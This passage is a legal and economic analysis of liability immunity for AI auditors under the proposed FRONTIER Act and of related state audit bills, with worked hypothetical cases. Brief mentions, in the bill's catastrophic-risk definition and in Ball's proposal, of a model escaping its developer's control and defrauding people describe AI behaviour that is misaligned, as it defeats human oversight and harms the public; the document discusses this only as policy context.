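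Developers could solve part of this problem themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers publish what testing they allow, set up a channel for reporting flaws and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for security research. The promise would need to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a developer can stop an outside tester by cutting off access.

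### What supporters and opponents have said

The sponsors' summary of the bill does not mention the immunity, although its paragraph on the section containing that clause covers licensing, access to records, subcontractors, false statements and penalties for developers. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said the bill would protect Americans and give developers "clear rules of the road", but he did not say why auditors should be immune.

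The bill's drafters seem to have worried about a shortage of auditors, which is the usual reason for an immunity like this, though the bill doesn't state this directly. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on the work, so they would never have to hire one if no qualified firm applied. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on how many licensed IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what prevents more firms from becoming IVOs.

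*What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office less than a week after the bill was introduced, collected praise from nine organizations. None of the quoted statements mentions the immunity. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the idea of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom said the government could revoke a verifier's license when its work did not hold up. But under the bill, a verifier that carelessly missed a catastrophic fault could lose its license without owing the victims any compensation.

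AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far and asked Congress to clarify "some of the auditing provisions", without naming them. In their earlier paper, Brundage and colleagues oppose blanket immunity and warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. The bill still lets victims sue the developer, so they would face that gap only if the developer couldn't pay or was also protected from liability. But the auditor's immunity depends mainly on whether it had a license, and it could keep that immunity after a careless assessment. This protection is much broader than the safe harbor Brundage and colleagues recommend.

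They are also wary of liability shields for developers. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a system in a way that best practices could not have prevented. They think almost everyone would be worse off if developers got a broad shield in return for a shallow audit by an unqualified auditor.

By contrast, the California business groups that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" wanted any framework for auditors to include "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. In the same letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, they also asked for clear standards so that companies, shareholders, the public and courts could rely on audit reports.

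The letter was not about the federal bill, and the groups had their own reasons for writing it, since their members include companies that would be audited and would want to recover their losses from a careless auditor. Still, the groups saw the lack of standards as a reason to build up the profession and hold it accountable, while supporters of immunity see it as a reason to protect auditors from juries.

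None of the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted represents trial lawyers or is a traditional consumer group. Trial lawyers and consumer groups have long objected to laws that stop injured people from suing. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the national trial lawyers' association opposed the 2005 public-health emergency law that supplies the FRONTIER Act's definition of willful misconduct. They argued that the law protected drug companies at the expense of patients. That objection would apply at least as strongly to the FRONTIER Act, since someone hurt by an AI system usually did not choose to use it.

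Congress has not settled the question. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the bill would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Ten days later the full text had still not been released (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so it was unclear whether auditors would keep the immunity.

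## How would the auditor immunity in the FRONTIER Act work?

Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, would give auditors immunity. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. Much of the wording matches the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, a 2005 law that protects companies and health workers from liability when they supply vaccines and other medical products in an emergency.

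### Who is immune

The clause protects an IVO that held a federal license "at the time of the assessment", even if it later loses the license. If an IVO approves a developer's safeguards in March, loses its license in June for poor work, and the model causes a disaster in September, the IVO is still immune for the March assessment.

Section 5(q) mentions only the IVO, whereas the PREP Act expressly protects the officials, agents and employees of the companies it covers. Under ordinary law, employees are personally liable for their own carelessness, so a family that could not sue the firm might sue the partner who signed the report. A court might extend the immunity to the partner, but the clause does not require it to. If the firm had promised to cover its partners' legal bills, as many firms do, it would still have to pay.

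The bill also does not state whether an IVO's subcontractors would get the immunity. An IVO may hire specialists for parts of an assessment, and the bill doesn't require them to have their own license. A subcontractor would "stand in the place of" the IVO and take on its duties.

It is also unclear which models the immunity covers. The clause applies to "a frontier model assessed by the IVO", but the bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's safeguards, not of a particular model. Suppose an IVO reports in January, and the developer releases a new model in March that causes a disaster in May. The IVO would argue that it had assessed the safeguards for all the developer's models, while the victims would reply that it had never examined the new one.

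### Which losses the immunity covers

The immunity applies to "all claims for loss" connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It probably bars claims by the developer and its insurer as well as by the people hurt.

The harm must pass the bill's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident, and the model must have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
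- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

Property includes intangible property, which would probably cover wiped data, but not a fall in a company's share price. The $6 million payroll error described earlier is far too small to count, so the immunity would not protect the auditor from that suit.

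If an attack kills 50 people and seriously injures nobody else, their families can sue the auditor for carelessness under ordinary state law, but if it kills 51, they can't. Most liability limits cap the amount a defendant pays, whereas the FRONTIER Act's immunity removes the whole claim once the harm is large enough. The auditor might therefore argue that the damage was more than $1 billion, and the victims that it was less, which is the reverse of what each side would usually argue.

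The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives slightly lower thresholds of "50+ deaths or serious injuries" and "$1B+", which would include an incident of exactly that size. The bill requires more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, and a court would follow the bill.

The wording leaves a court with two other problems. First, a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm above the thresholds, so an auditor might claim immunity after an attack that could have killed hundreds but killed 30. The more natural reading is that the risk materializes only when the harm passes the threshold. Second, the risk must have been "foreseeable", so an auditor claiming immunity would have to argue that the disaster was foreseeable, even if its other defense was that no careful auditor could have seen it coming.

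### What counts as willful misconduct

Under the definition borrowed from the PREP Act, an act or failure to act qualifies only if the person did it in all three of these ways:

- "intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose"
- "knowingly without legal or factual justification"
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that it was "highly probable that the harm will outweigh the benefit"

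The PREP Act adds that courts must treat this as a stricter standard than any form of negligence or recklessness. So an auditor that skipped half its tests and didn't care about the result would probably still be immune.

Most court decisions on this part of the PREP Act came from COVID-19 cases. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered lawsuits by families of people who had died of the disease in two New Jersey nursing homes. The homes argued that the Act let them move the cases to federal court. The judges held that the Act creates a federal claim only for willful misconduct. The families had alleged negligence, so the cases went back to state court, where the homes could still argue that they were immune. Other federal appeals courts have reached similar results.

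State courts have applied PREP Act immunity to serious mistakes. In 2021, a school clinic in Brattleboro, Vermont, vaccinated a six-year-old whose father had refused consent, after staff labeled the boy with another child's name. The Vermont Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the PREP Act barred the family's lawsuit.

In a North Carolina case, a family said that clinic workers had knowingly vaccinated a 14-year-old without his or his mother's consent. The state's courts held that the PREP Act blocked a claim for battery, which means deliberate unwanted contact. The Act's exception covers only death and serious physical injury, so it did not help the family, whose complaint was about consent. But in 2025 the North Carolina Supreme Court let claims under the state constitution continue.

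A ruling from Utah suggests that contracts may limit the immunity too. Brianne Dressen, a volunteer in AstraZeneca's vaccine trial who says the injection disabled her, sued the company for breaking its promise to cover the cost of injuries. In 2024 a federal judge let the contract claim go ahead despite the PREP Act. The bill's wording on "claims for loss" is nearly the same as that Act's, so a developer might try the same argument if an IVO had promised in writing to pay for faulty work. But a developer complaining of a bad audit, rather than a broken promise to pay, might find it harder to separate its claim from the catastrophe.

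No plaintiff appears to have won damages for willful misconduct over a COVID-19 product. Many of the claims were about mistakes, so this does not prove the exception is useless, but it is a poor sign for anyone hoping to use it against an auditor.

### Proving it

Victims would need "clear and convincing evidence" that the IVO committed willful misconduct and that this misconduct caused the death or injury. This standard is higher than the one in most civil cases, where plaintiffs only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not, but lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction.

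Causation may be the harder part to prove. The family of a hospital patient who died would have to show what would have happened if the auditor had told the truth. The developer might have released the model anyway, and the Secretary of Commerce might not have suspended it.

The IVO also has a complete defense. As a matter of law, it has not committed willful misconduct if it met its duties under section 5 and complied with all applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations from the Under Secretary. The value of this defense depends on rules that nobody has written yet. It probably wouldn't protect an auditor that lied, because section 5(o) prohibits an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report. An auditor that told the truth and followed the rules would rarely meet the definition of willful misconduct anyway, so the defense may mainly end weak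 lawsuits sooner.

The bill also delays discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Victims could not get discovery until the IVO had a reasonable chance to file a motion to dismiss and, if it filed one, until the judge ruled on it. Federal judges dismiss complaints that don't contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and here the key fact is what the auditor knew. Victims would start with only the redacted public report. Once the full version reaches the Under Secretary, it is exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

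Victims could get around this delay by suing the developer first and asking for its copy of the full report and its emails with the IVO, because the bill delays discovery only in suits against the IVO under this exception. The developer might want to help if the documents showed that the IVO had misled it. But the bill sets no filing deadline for claims against the IVO, so the general four-year limit for newer federal claims would probably apply, and a large case against a developer could easily take that long.

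In some ways the bill is easier on victims than the PREP Act, which sends all willful misconduct cases to one federal court in Washington, D.C. and requires a sworn statement from a doctor. The bill allows cases in any appropriate federal district court and does not require a doctor's statement. The court would generally apply the law of the state where the misconduct took place, which may be where the auditor works rather than where the victims live.

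However, the PREP Act also set up a government fund that can compensate people injured by a covered product without proof of fault. The fund has rejected nearly all of the COVID-19 claims it has decided, so it has not been a generous substitute for lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act does not create such a fund.

### Three outcomes for the invented auditor

Suppose the invented auditor, with its $10 million in assets and $20 million of insurance, is a licensed IVO.

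When an incident damages property but injures no one, the auditor's immunity depends on whether the damage exceeds $1 billion. If it does, by even one dollar, the auditor owes nothing, even if it knowingly lied, because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury. If the damage is exactly $1 billion, the auditor has no immunity, and the owners can sue it for negligence and collect up to $30 million. In both cases, the owners can sue the developer.

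If an auditor carelessly forgets a test that would have exposed a fault, and the fault kills 60 people, their families can't sue the auditor, because the deaths exceed the threshold and carelessness is not willful misconduct. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the families would have claims of $600 million against the developer. The auditor's $30 million would have covered 5% of that.

Suppose an auditor's tests show that a model would help criminals shut down hospital computers, but to keep the client, the partner signs a report denying this, and sixty people die. The families can try to use the exception to the auditor's immunity. They have a good argument that the partner had no factual justification for the report. They would probably also persuade a court that deceiving the government is a wrongful purpose, although the auditor would reply that it only wanted to keep a customer.

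The comparison of harm and benefit is harder. In the invented case, the chance of the disaster was only 2% a year even if the auditor did no work, so the $600 million of harm amounts to an average loss of $12 million a year. A successful frontier model could easily be worth far more than that to its users, so the auditor could argue that nobody could think it "highly probable" that the harm would outweigh the benefit. The families would answer that the court should weigh the benefits of the false report, which had no legitimate benefit. The PREP Act definition concerns medical products, and it's unclear which comparison a court would make for an audit. The families would have a much stronger case if the auditor knew that criminals were already using the model against hospitals.

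Professional indemnity policies usually exclude deliberate dishonesty, so the auditor's $20 million policy might not pay even if the families won. The families might then collect only the auditor's own $10 million, or about $167,000 for each death.

| Outcome | Can victims sue the auditor? | Most they could collect from it |
|---|---|---|
| Property loss just over $1 billion | No, even if it lied | Nothing |
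| Sixty deaths, careless report | No | Nothing |
| Sixty deaths, knowingly false report | Yes, if they can prove willful misconduct | About $10 million, or $30 million if its insurer pays |

### Who stays exposed

Developers would get no immunity. Section 9 would override some state rules on AI audits and reporting, but it would preserve generally applicable state laws, including negligence law. If a court found both the developer and the IVO at fault for a catastrophe, the developer probably could not make the IVO pay a share of the damages.

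The outside auditors who do the yearly compliance audit under section 4(c) need "demonstrated competence" but not a license, so they also appear to be unprotected. After a disaster, victims could sue the auditor that checked whether the developer followed its own framework, but not the one that judged whether the safeguards were adequate. Some states let a victim collect the full damages from any one defendant at fault, which would give victims even more reason to sue the compliance auditor.

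A firm could reduce this risk by getting a license. If an IVO also did the compliance audit for the same developer, its immunity would probably cover both jobs, because the clause protects it against all claims connected with a model it assessed. Licensed IVOs might therefore be able to offer compliance audits more cheaply than competitors who have to insure against a catastrophe. This would work only for the largest developers, because the bill's definition of an assessment covers only reviews of developers large enough to need an IVO. An IVO that reviewed a smaller company would probably have no immunity for that work.

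### What the bill has instead of lawsuits

The main penalty an IVO would face is losing its license. The Under Secretary must write rules requiring revocation if the IVO misled the government about its methods, departed from its approved plan in a way that seriously weakened its work, lost its independence from the AI industry, used obsolete methods or broke its duties under section 5.

The government must also revoke the license if models the IVO verified fail to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". An IVO can keep its license by showing that it reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened only because the developer didn't make them. An IVO that did competent work but missed the fault would still lose its license, whereas negligence law would excuse it.

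It could also be lenient, because the standard only requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the invented case, the average loss is at most $20 million a year, so a model that brings its users $100 million of benefits a year would meet the standard even if the auditor did no work. A disaster alone would not prove that the model fell short, and the auditor could pass this test, though it would still risk revocation for departing from its plan.

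Revoking a license would also be awkward for the government. The Under Secretary can license an IVO only after finding that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard, so revoking the license because the IVO's methods failed would mean admitting that the approval was a mistake. The rules would let panels of outside experts advise on licensing and revocation, which may help.

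An IVO would have to report where its money comes from and audit its own staff and leadership for independence. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report would also cover how independent IVOs are, but the developer would still choose and pay its assessor.

The reporting rules are stronger. An IVO must send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a softer final version after seeing it. The report must describe any limits on the information the IVO received. Both the developer and the IVO must keep the full report and supporting records for at least five years. The IVO can also report a developer's violations to federal and state prosecutors.

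But the ban on auditor misrepresentation does not appear to carry a fine. The bill has civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the assessment rules or misrepresent facts in their own responses, but no equivalent for IVOs. A dishonest IVO would lose its license. Its staff might also face criminal charges, because knowingly giving a government agency a materially false statement is already a federal crime. The immunity covers only claims for loss, so it wouldn't stop a prosecution. Prison is a serious threat to a partner who would lie, but prosecutors have to prove that the person knew the statement was false, so it does little to prevent carelessness.

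### The June draft and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026, and later split into 11 bills, according to Saxena.

Section 112 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covered "audits and assessments" by IVOs. The draft defined these as a licensed IVO's single review of whether a developer had complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. The July bill split this review in two and gave the compliance part to auditors who don't need a license. Compliance auditors have no immunity because of this split, although that may have been an oversight.

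The July definition of catastrophic risk, on which the immunity depends, requires the harm to come from a single incident and includes cyber weapons in the list of weapons. The June version did neither. Under the single-incident requirement, a model that helped criminals carry out many smaller attacks would not trigger the immunity if no single attack passed the threshold. Adding cyber weapons extends the immunity to attacks such as the one on the invented hospital, if they are large enough.

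The June draft also would have protected AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but the FRONTIER Act does not. The omission matters for the willful misconduct exception because an employee who saw the real test results may be the only source of evidence before discovery begins.

LegiScan lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte thought the package could be combined into one bill for a floor vote in December. But Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms, and any bill that has not passed before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 will expire.

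Trahan seems likely to reintroduce the bill in a different form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It would also leave stronger state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast reported, and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

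Fathom had asked in July for a power similar to the outline's power to order fixes, so that the government could act before a catastrophe was imminent. That power would make an IVO's warnings more useful, because the government could respond less drastically than by suspending the model. It could also expose the IVO to more lawsuits over mistaken warnings, which section 5(q) does not cover.

Neither Lau and colleagues nor Broadband Breakfast mentions any change to the immunity when describing the revision, and no amendment to section 5(q) had appeared by early December.

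## What protection do the states offer to auditors and audited companies?

No state appears to have given auditors anything like the immunity in the FRONTIER Act. Legislators in Ohio and Minnesota have instead proposed to protect the audited company with a developer presumption. California considered stronger protection for companies in 2025 but dropped it before passing its law in 2026. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which certification helps a company in court. Illinois lawmakers voted to make audits compulsory, and Virginia is studying the idea.

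### The presumption in Ohio's bill

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would let the state attorney general license IVOs. No company would have to use one, but a company that did would gain an advantage in court. Section 3755.11 creates "a rebuttable presumption against liability" in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI system. The presumption applies if three things are true:

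- a licensed IVO had verified the system at the time of the injury
- the injury came from a risk that the IVO's license covers and that it had verified this system for
- the system belongs to the market segment, if any, that the license names

The condition about risk matters because IVOs would verify systems only for specific risks. Each applicant would choose the risks it wanted to verify, and the attorney general would list the approved ones in the license. Suppose an IVO had verified a model only for its safety with children, and criminals used it to shut down a hospital's computers. The family of a patient who died could sue the developer under ordinary negligence law. The payroll company that lost $6 million in the earlier example could also sue, because the presumption doesn't cover purely financial losses.

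The timing condition is more favorable to companies. An IVO must withdraw its verification if the company breaks the IVO's requirements, refuses to cooperate with monitoring, ignores its own governance plans or fails to make prescribed fixes. The company keeps the presumption until the IVO does so, however long that takes. An IVO may also change its standards as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to reject the change. A company that passed under a standard the attorney general later rejected would apparently keep the presumption for injuries that happened in the meantime.

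### How an injured person could defeat it

An injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, the same high standard as in the FRONTIER Act's exception for willful misconduct. The evidence must show that the defendant did at least one of the following:

- committed intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- obtained the verification through material misrepresentations or omissions
- failed to do what it had told the IVO it would do
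- failed to meet a condition of the verification
- kept a new risk, a known weakness in its safeguards or other required information from the IVO
- failed to make a fix that the IVO had prescribed

It must also show that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning one close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

Ordinary carelessness is not one of the grounds for rebutting the presumption. If a developer told the IVO everything and followed every instruction but overlooked a fault that a competent engineer would have caught, the injured person would lose, however strong the proof of carelessness. An honest developer would also keep the presumption if the IVO skipped a test and verified a dangerous system. Although the presumption is called "rebuttable", it is close to immunity from negligence claims for any company that deals honestly with its verifier.

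The list does give companies a good reason to be honest. A developer's lawyers might normally advise it to tell an outside examiner as little as possible, since anything it discloses could become evidence in a lawsuit. Under the Ohio bill, a developer that hides a known risk could lose its protection. That would help with one of the main weaknesses of current AI audits, their dependence on the developer's candor.

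However, causation could make the exception hard to use. If the developer hid a test result showing that its model could help attack hospitals, it would argue that this made no difference because the IVO would have verified the model anyway. The family would have to prove otherwise, which would be hardest if the IVO was lax, because a lax IVO might have verified the model even if it had seen the result.

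### Minnesota's shorter version

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) has the same three conditions but no list of misconduct, no standard of proof and no rule about causation. Courts would have to decide what evidence is enough to defeat the presumption.

Under Minnesota's general rule of evidence, a presumption makes the other side produce some evidence but does not change who has to prove the case. Someone suing for negligence must already produce evidence of carelessness and prove it, so the presumption would change very little if this rule applied. A company's lawyers would argue that legislators must have meant it to do more, since the section's title begins with "Limited liability". Injured people would probably do better under this text than under Ohio's, but neither side could be sure until an appeals court ruled.

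The Minnesota bill would also require IVOs to keep all their records of each verification for ten years, while Ohio's would require them to keep only the documents supporting their annual reports. Minnesota's rule would be more useful to an injured person trying to show what a developer told its IVO or what the IVO failed to check.

### Where these bills leave the auditor

Neither bill has a clause protecting the IVO. Under Ohio's rule, an honest developer is safe from negligence claims, so the IVO may be the only party that an injured person can sue for carelessness. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave victims a claim against the developer, which usually has far more money than the IVO.

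An IVO might still try to claim the presumption for itself, because both bills apply it to any civil action over harm caused by a verified system and don't limit it to the companies that build or use the system. An Ohio court would probably reject that claim, because the Ohio bill's list of misconduct treats "the defendant" and the IVO as different parties. Minnesota's bill is less clear on this point.

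Both bills would punish the IVO through its license. The state must revoke the license if a verified system causes material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to prevent, even if the IVO did competent work. The state may first give the IVO a chance to correct the problem. Revocation would not help the person whose injury led to it, because the company met the conditions for the presumption on the day of the injury. But it could hurt the IVO's other clients, who would apparently lose the presumption for later injuries because it requires verification by a licensed IVO. This gives companies a reason to avoid careless IVOs, but it could also make an attorney general reluctant to revoke the license of an IVO with many large clients.

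Neither bill seems likely to become law soon. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a letter in which TechNet, a technology trade group, still called Ohio's bill a proposal. That bill will expire at the end of the year unless it passes. Minnesota's legislature ended its two-year session in May. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a later essay from the Institute for Law & AI, names Connecticut as the state that has gone furthest with IVOs, which suggests that the Minnesota bill did not pass.

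### The bargain behind the bills

These bills grew out of a proposal by Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was a fellow at Fathom, which turned the proposal into model legislation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that a government commission should license several competing private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that earned a certificate could not be sued for harm caused by other people's misuse of their models, unless the developers themselves had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

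Ball accepts that lawsuits should cover some harms. If a company's model escaped from a test and defrauded people, he thinks the victims should probably be able to sue the company. But he objects to suing developers over what their customers do. He compares AI to telephones and electricity, whose providers don't pay damages for crimes committed with their services. Negligence law depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and he argues that almost any misuse of a general-purpose intelligence is foreseeable, so developers could be liable for nearly everything people do with it.

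He also argues that lawyers tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault. Like supporters of auditor protection, he worries that juries would set the first safety standards. He adds that only about half of the money paid out in injury lawsuits goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines.

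The comparison with telephones is weak because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use it, while a phone company can't make a phone line refuse to carry a fraudster's call. Ball himself lists resistance to manipulation and monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks that only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility for. Removing misuse lawsuits would remove one reason to do that work well, so the proposal depends on the private bodies giving developers a better one. He also notes that many providers with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated companies in America, whereas his system would be voluntary.

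The figures on compensation don't support his proposal much either. They are a good argument for a fund like the vaccine program, but he doesn't propose one. Someone hurt by a misuse covered by the liability protection would get nothing from the developer and would have to hope that the criminal could pay.

Ball offers some softer versions of the protection. It could cover only incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, with a presumption of reasonable care or no protection above it. The FRONTIER Act's auditor immunity does the reverse and starts only above its thresholds. Another option is a presumption against all injury claims, though Ball expected this to deter some companies from joining.

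Ohio's bill resembles that last option, because it covers a system's own malfunctions as well as misuse by others. Ball's main proposal would be stricter on companies in one respect, because a developer would lose protection for gross negligence, which is not on Ohio's list. It would also be stricter on careless private bodies, because it explicitly removes protection from all of a body's clients if the government revokes the body's license.

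### How California dropped its shield

California's SB 813 began as a stronger version of this bargain. The March 2025 text created an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if the injured person proves every part of it. Anyone sued over a system could use this defense if a state-designated certifier had approved the system by the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

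The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis described a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer, and the bill's only penalty for the certifier would be losing its designation. The analysis also warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them could help prove intent. It noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

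The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, argued that weak certificates are the main problem, because a liability shield changes the result only when the certificate is weak. If a certifier sets good standards, a company can already tell a court that it followed them and so took reasonable care. If the standards are poor, the group said, the shield takes away the rights of people who deserve compensation.

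The lawyers' objection is mostly right, although it leaves out two benefits to careful companies. A shield protects them from juries that mistake careful work for careless work and spares them some of the cost of a trial. The lawyers also earn fees from such lawsuits. But their objection also applies to Ohio's bill, where a victim can't defeat the presumption by showing that the IVO's standards were too low. The bill's only safeguards against low standards are the attorney general's review of the IVO's plan and the possibility that the IVO could lose its license.

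A coalition of advocacy groups pointed to another gap in the 2025 text, which would have let a developer keep its defense even after its certifier had begun to withdraw approval. Ohio's bill has the same gap, though the victim could use a failure to make prescribed fixes against the developer.

After these objections, the bill's author agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer had taken due care. An injured person could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. People suing for negligence must bring such evidence anyway, so the presumption gave developers very little protection and would defeat almost no negligence claims. Ohio's bill also creates a "rebuttable presumption", but that one would defeat most negligence claims.

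The bill did not pass that year. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight*, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said in October 2025 that a refined version would return in 2026 with a different type of legal protection, and that similar bills would appear in other states. The next version dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission to designate IVOs, according to CalMatters' record of the bill's versions.

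By June 2026, the commission's job was to write two sets of standards, one for systems that met the minimum requirements of state law and one for systems that went well beyond them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to cover fields as different as health care and transportation. Legislators removed the commission in August.

The Senate approved the final text 37–0 on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, as GovBuddy's copy shows. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

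The law roughly matches what the Consumer Attorneys wanted on this issue. A developer can tell a jury that its system passed an audit based on standards identified under the law, and the injured person can argue that the audit was poor. Failing to meet one of those standards does not by itself make a company liable.

Newsom signed AB 1405, the auditor registry law, on the same day. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' summary lists no protection from lawsuits for these auditors. The public can report misconduct, and violators can be removed from the registry and referred to the state attorney general.

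The registry law could even help people who sue auditors. California courts sometimes presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened. A court could apply that presumption to an auditor who broke one of the registry law's rules, such as the ban on seeking a job with a client during an audit.

### Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026. It requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. The California committee's account of the bill mentions no protection for the auditor or the developer. By July 1, Governor JB Pritzker had the bill and had signaled that he would sign it. Illinois bills become law if the governor doesn't act within 60 days of receiving them, so SB 315 should have become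 law by the end of August unless he vetoed it.

Illinois would therefore guarantee a market for audits without offering a liability shield. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Illinois courts treat a breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, so a plaintiff could use the statute against an auditor that ignored an established practice. Injured people would still have a fairly weak claim, though, because this is only a compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act might override some of these state audit rules.

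Connecticut's law, enacted in spring 2026, sets up a pilot lasting several years in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. LawAI says that their certification would help companies in court "without entirely shielding them from liability". That could mean that the audit is one piece of evidence, as under California's rule, or that it creates a presumption that an injured person can rebut. A company deciding whether to pay for certification would need to know which, because a strong presumption could be worth far more than the right to show a jury a certificate. LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance than let them choose their own IVOs.

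| Measure | Who gets protection | Protection from what | How they lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | Companies sued over a verified system | Claims for injury or property damage from the verified risk | Clear and convincing proof of listed misconduct that caused the injury |
| Minnesota SF 4636 (proposed, probably dead) | Same as Ohio | Same as Ohio | No rule in the text; possibly ordinary evidence of fault |
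| California SB 813, March 2025 (abandoned) | Anyone sued over a certified system | Claims for injury or property damage | Proof of intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, as enacted | Nobody | Nothing, but a jury may consider the audit | Does not apply |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed) | Apparently nobody | Nothing | Does not apply |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted) | Certified companies | Part of their legal risk | Depends on how much weight a court must give the certificate |
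| Ball's proposal | Certified developers | Claims over misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, or loss of certification |

Virginia's HB 797 would originally have added rules on IVOs to the state code, according to the introduced text of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026). Legislators turned it into a study. The enacted version directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate the feasibility and effects of a framework for IVOs and report its recommendations to legislative committees, according to PolicyRisk. The governor approved it on April 8, 2026, and it took effect on July 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The commission will have to consider whether an IVO that verified a dangerous system should have to pay the people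 the system hurt, a question the Ohio and Minnesota bills don't settle.

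## Do auditors take less care when they cannot be sued?

When accountants became harder to sue, they usually gave fewer warnings about clients in trouble. AI auditors would probably also become less careful if Congress made them immune, but the size of the effect would depend on how much they could pay in damages. A small auditor could pay so little of a $1 billion loss that the threat of a lawsuit may hardly affect how it works.

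### The auditor's choice

Suppose the auditor in the invented case cares only about money and decides how much to spend on its work. If it spends x million dollars, the yearly chance that it misses the fault and the $1 billion loss happens is 0.02 × e^(−x), so each extra $1 million of work cuts the chance by 63%. With no work the chance is 2%, and with $3 million of work it is 0.1%, as in the original example.

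The auditor chooses how much to spend, x, to minimize that spending plus its own average loss. If a disaster would cost it S million dollars, the total is x + S × 0.02 × e^(−x). The total is smallest when the last dollar of work saves exactly one dollar of average loss, which happens when x equals the natural logarithm of S/50. If S is 50 or less, even the first dollar of work saves the auditor less than a dollar, so it does none.

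| What a disaster would cost the auditor | What it spends on the audit | Yearly chance of the disaster | Average yearly loss for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole $1 billion | $3.0 million | 0.1% | $1.0 million |
| Its own $10 million and a $60 million license | $0.34 million | 1.4% | $14.3 million |
| The license alone, because it is immune | $0.18 million | 1.7% | $16.7 million |
| Its own $10 million alone | Nothing | 2% | $20 million |

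The hypothetical auditor would spend about $3.0 million on care if it had to bear the whole loss, which is also the best amount for everyone combined. But it cannot lose more than it has, and Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. The auditor has $70 million to lose, consisting of $10 million of its own and a license worth $60 million in future profits, so it spends about a ninth of the best amount.

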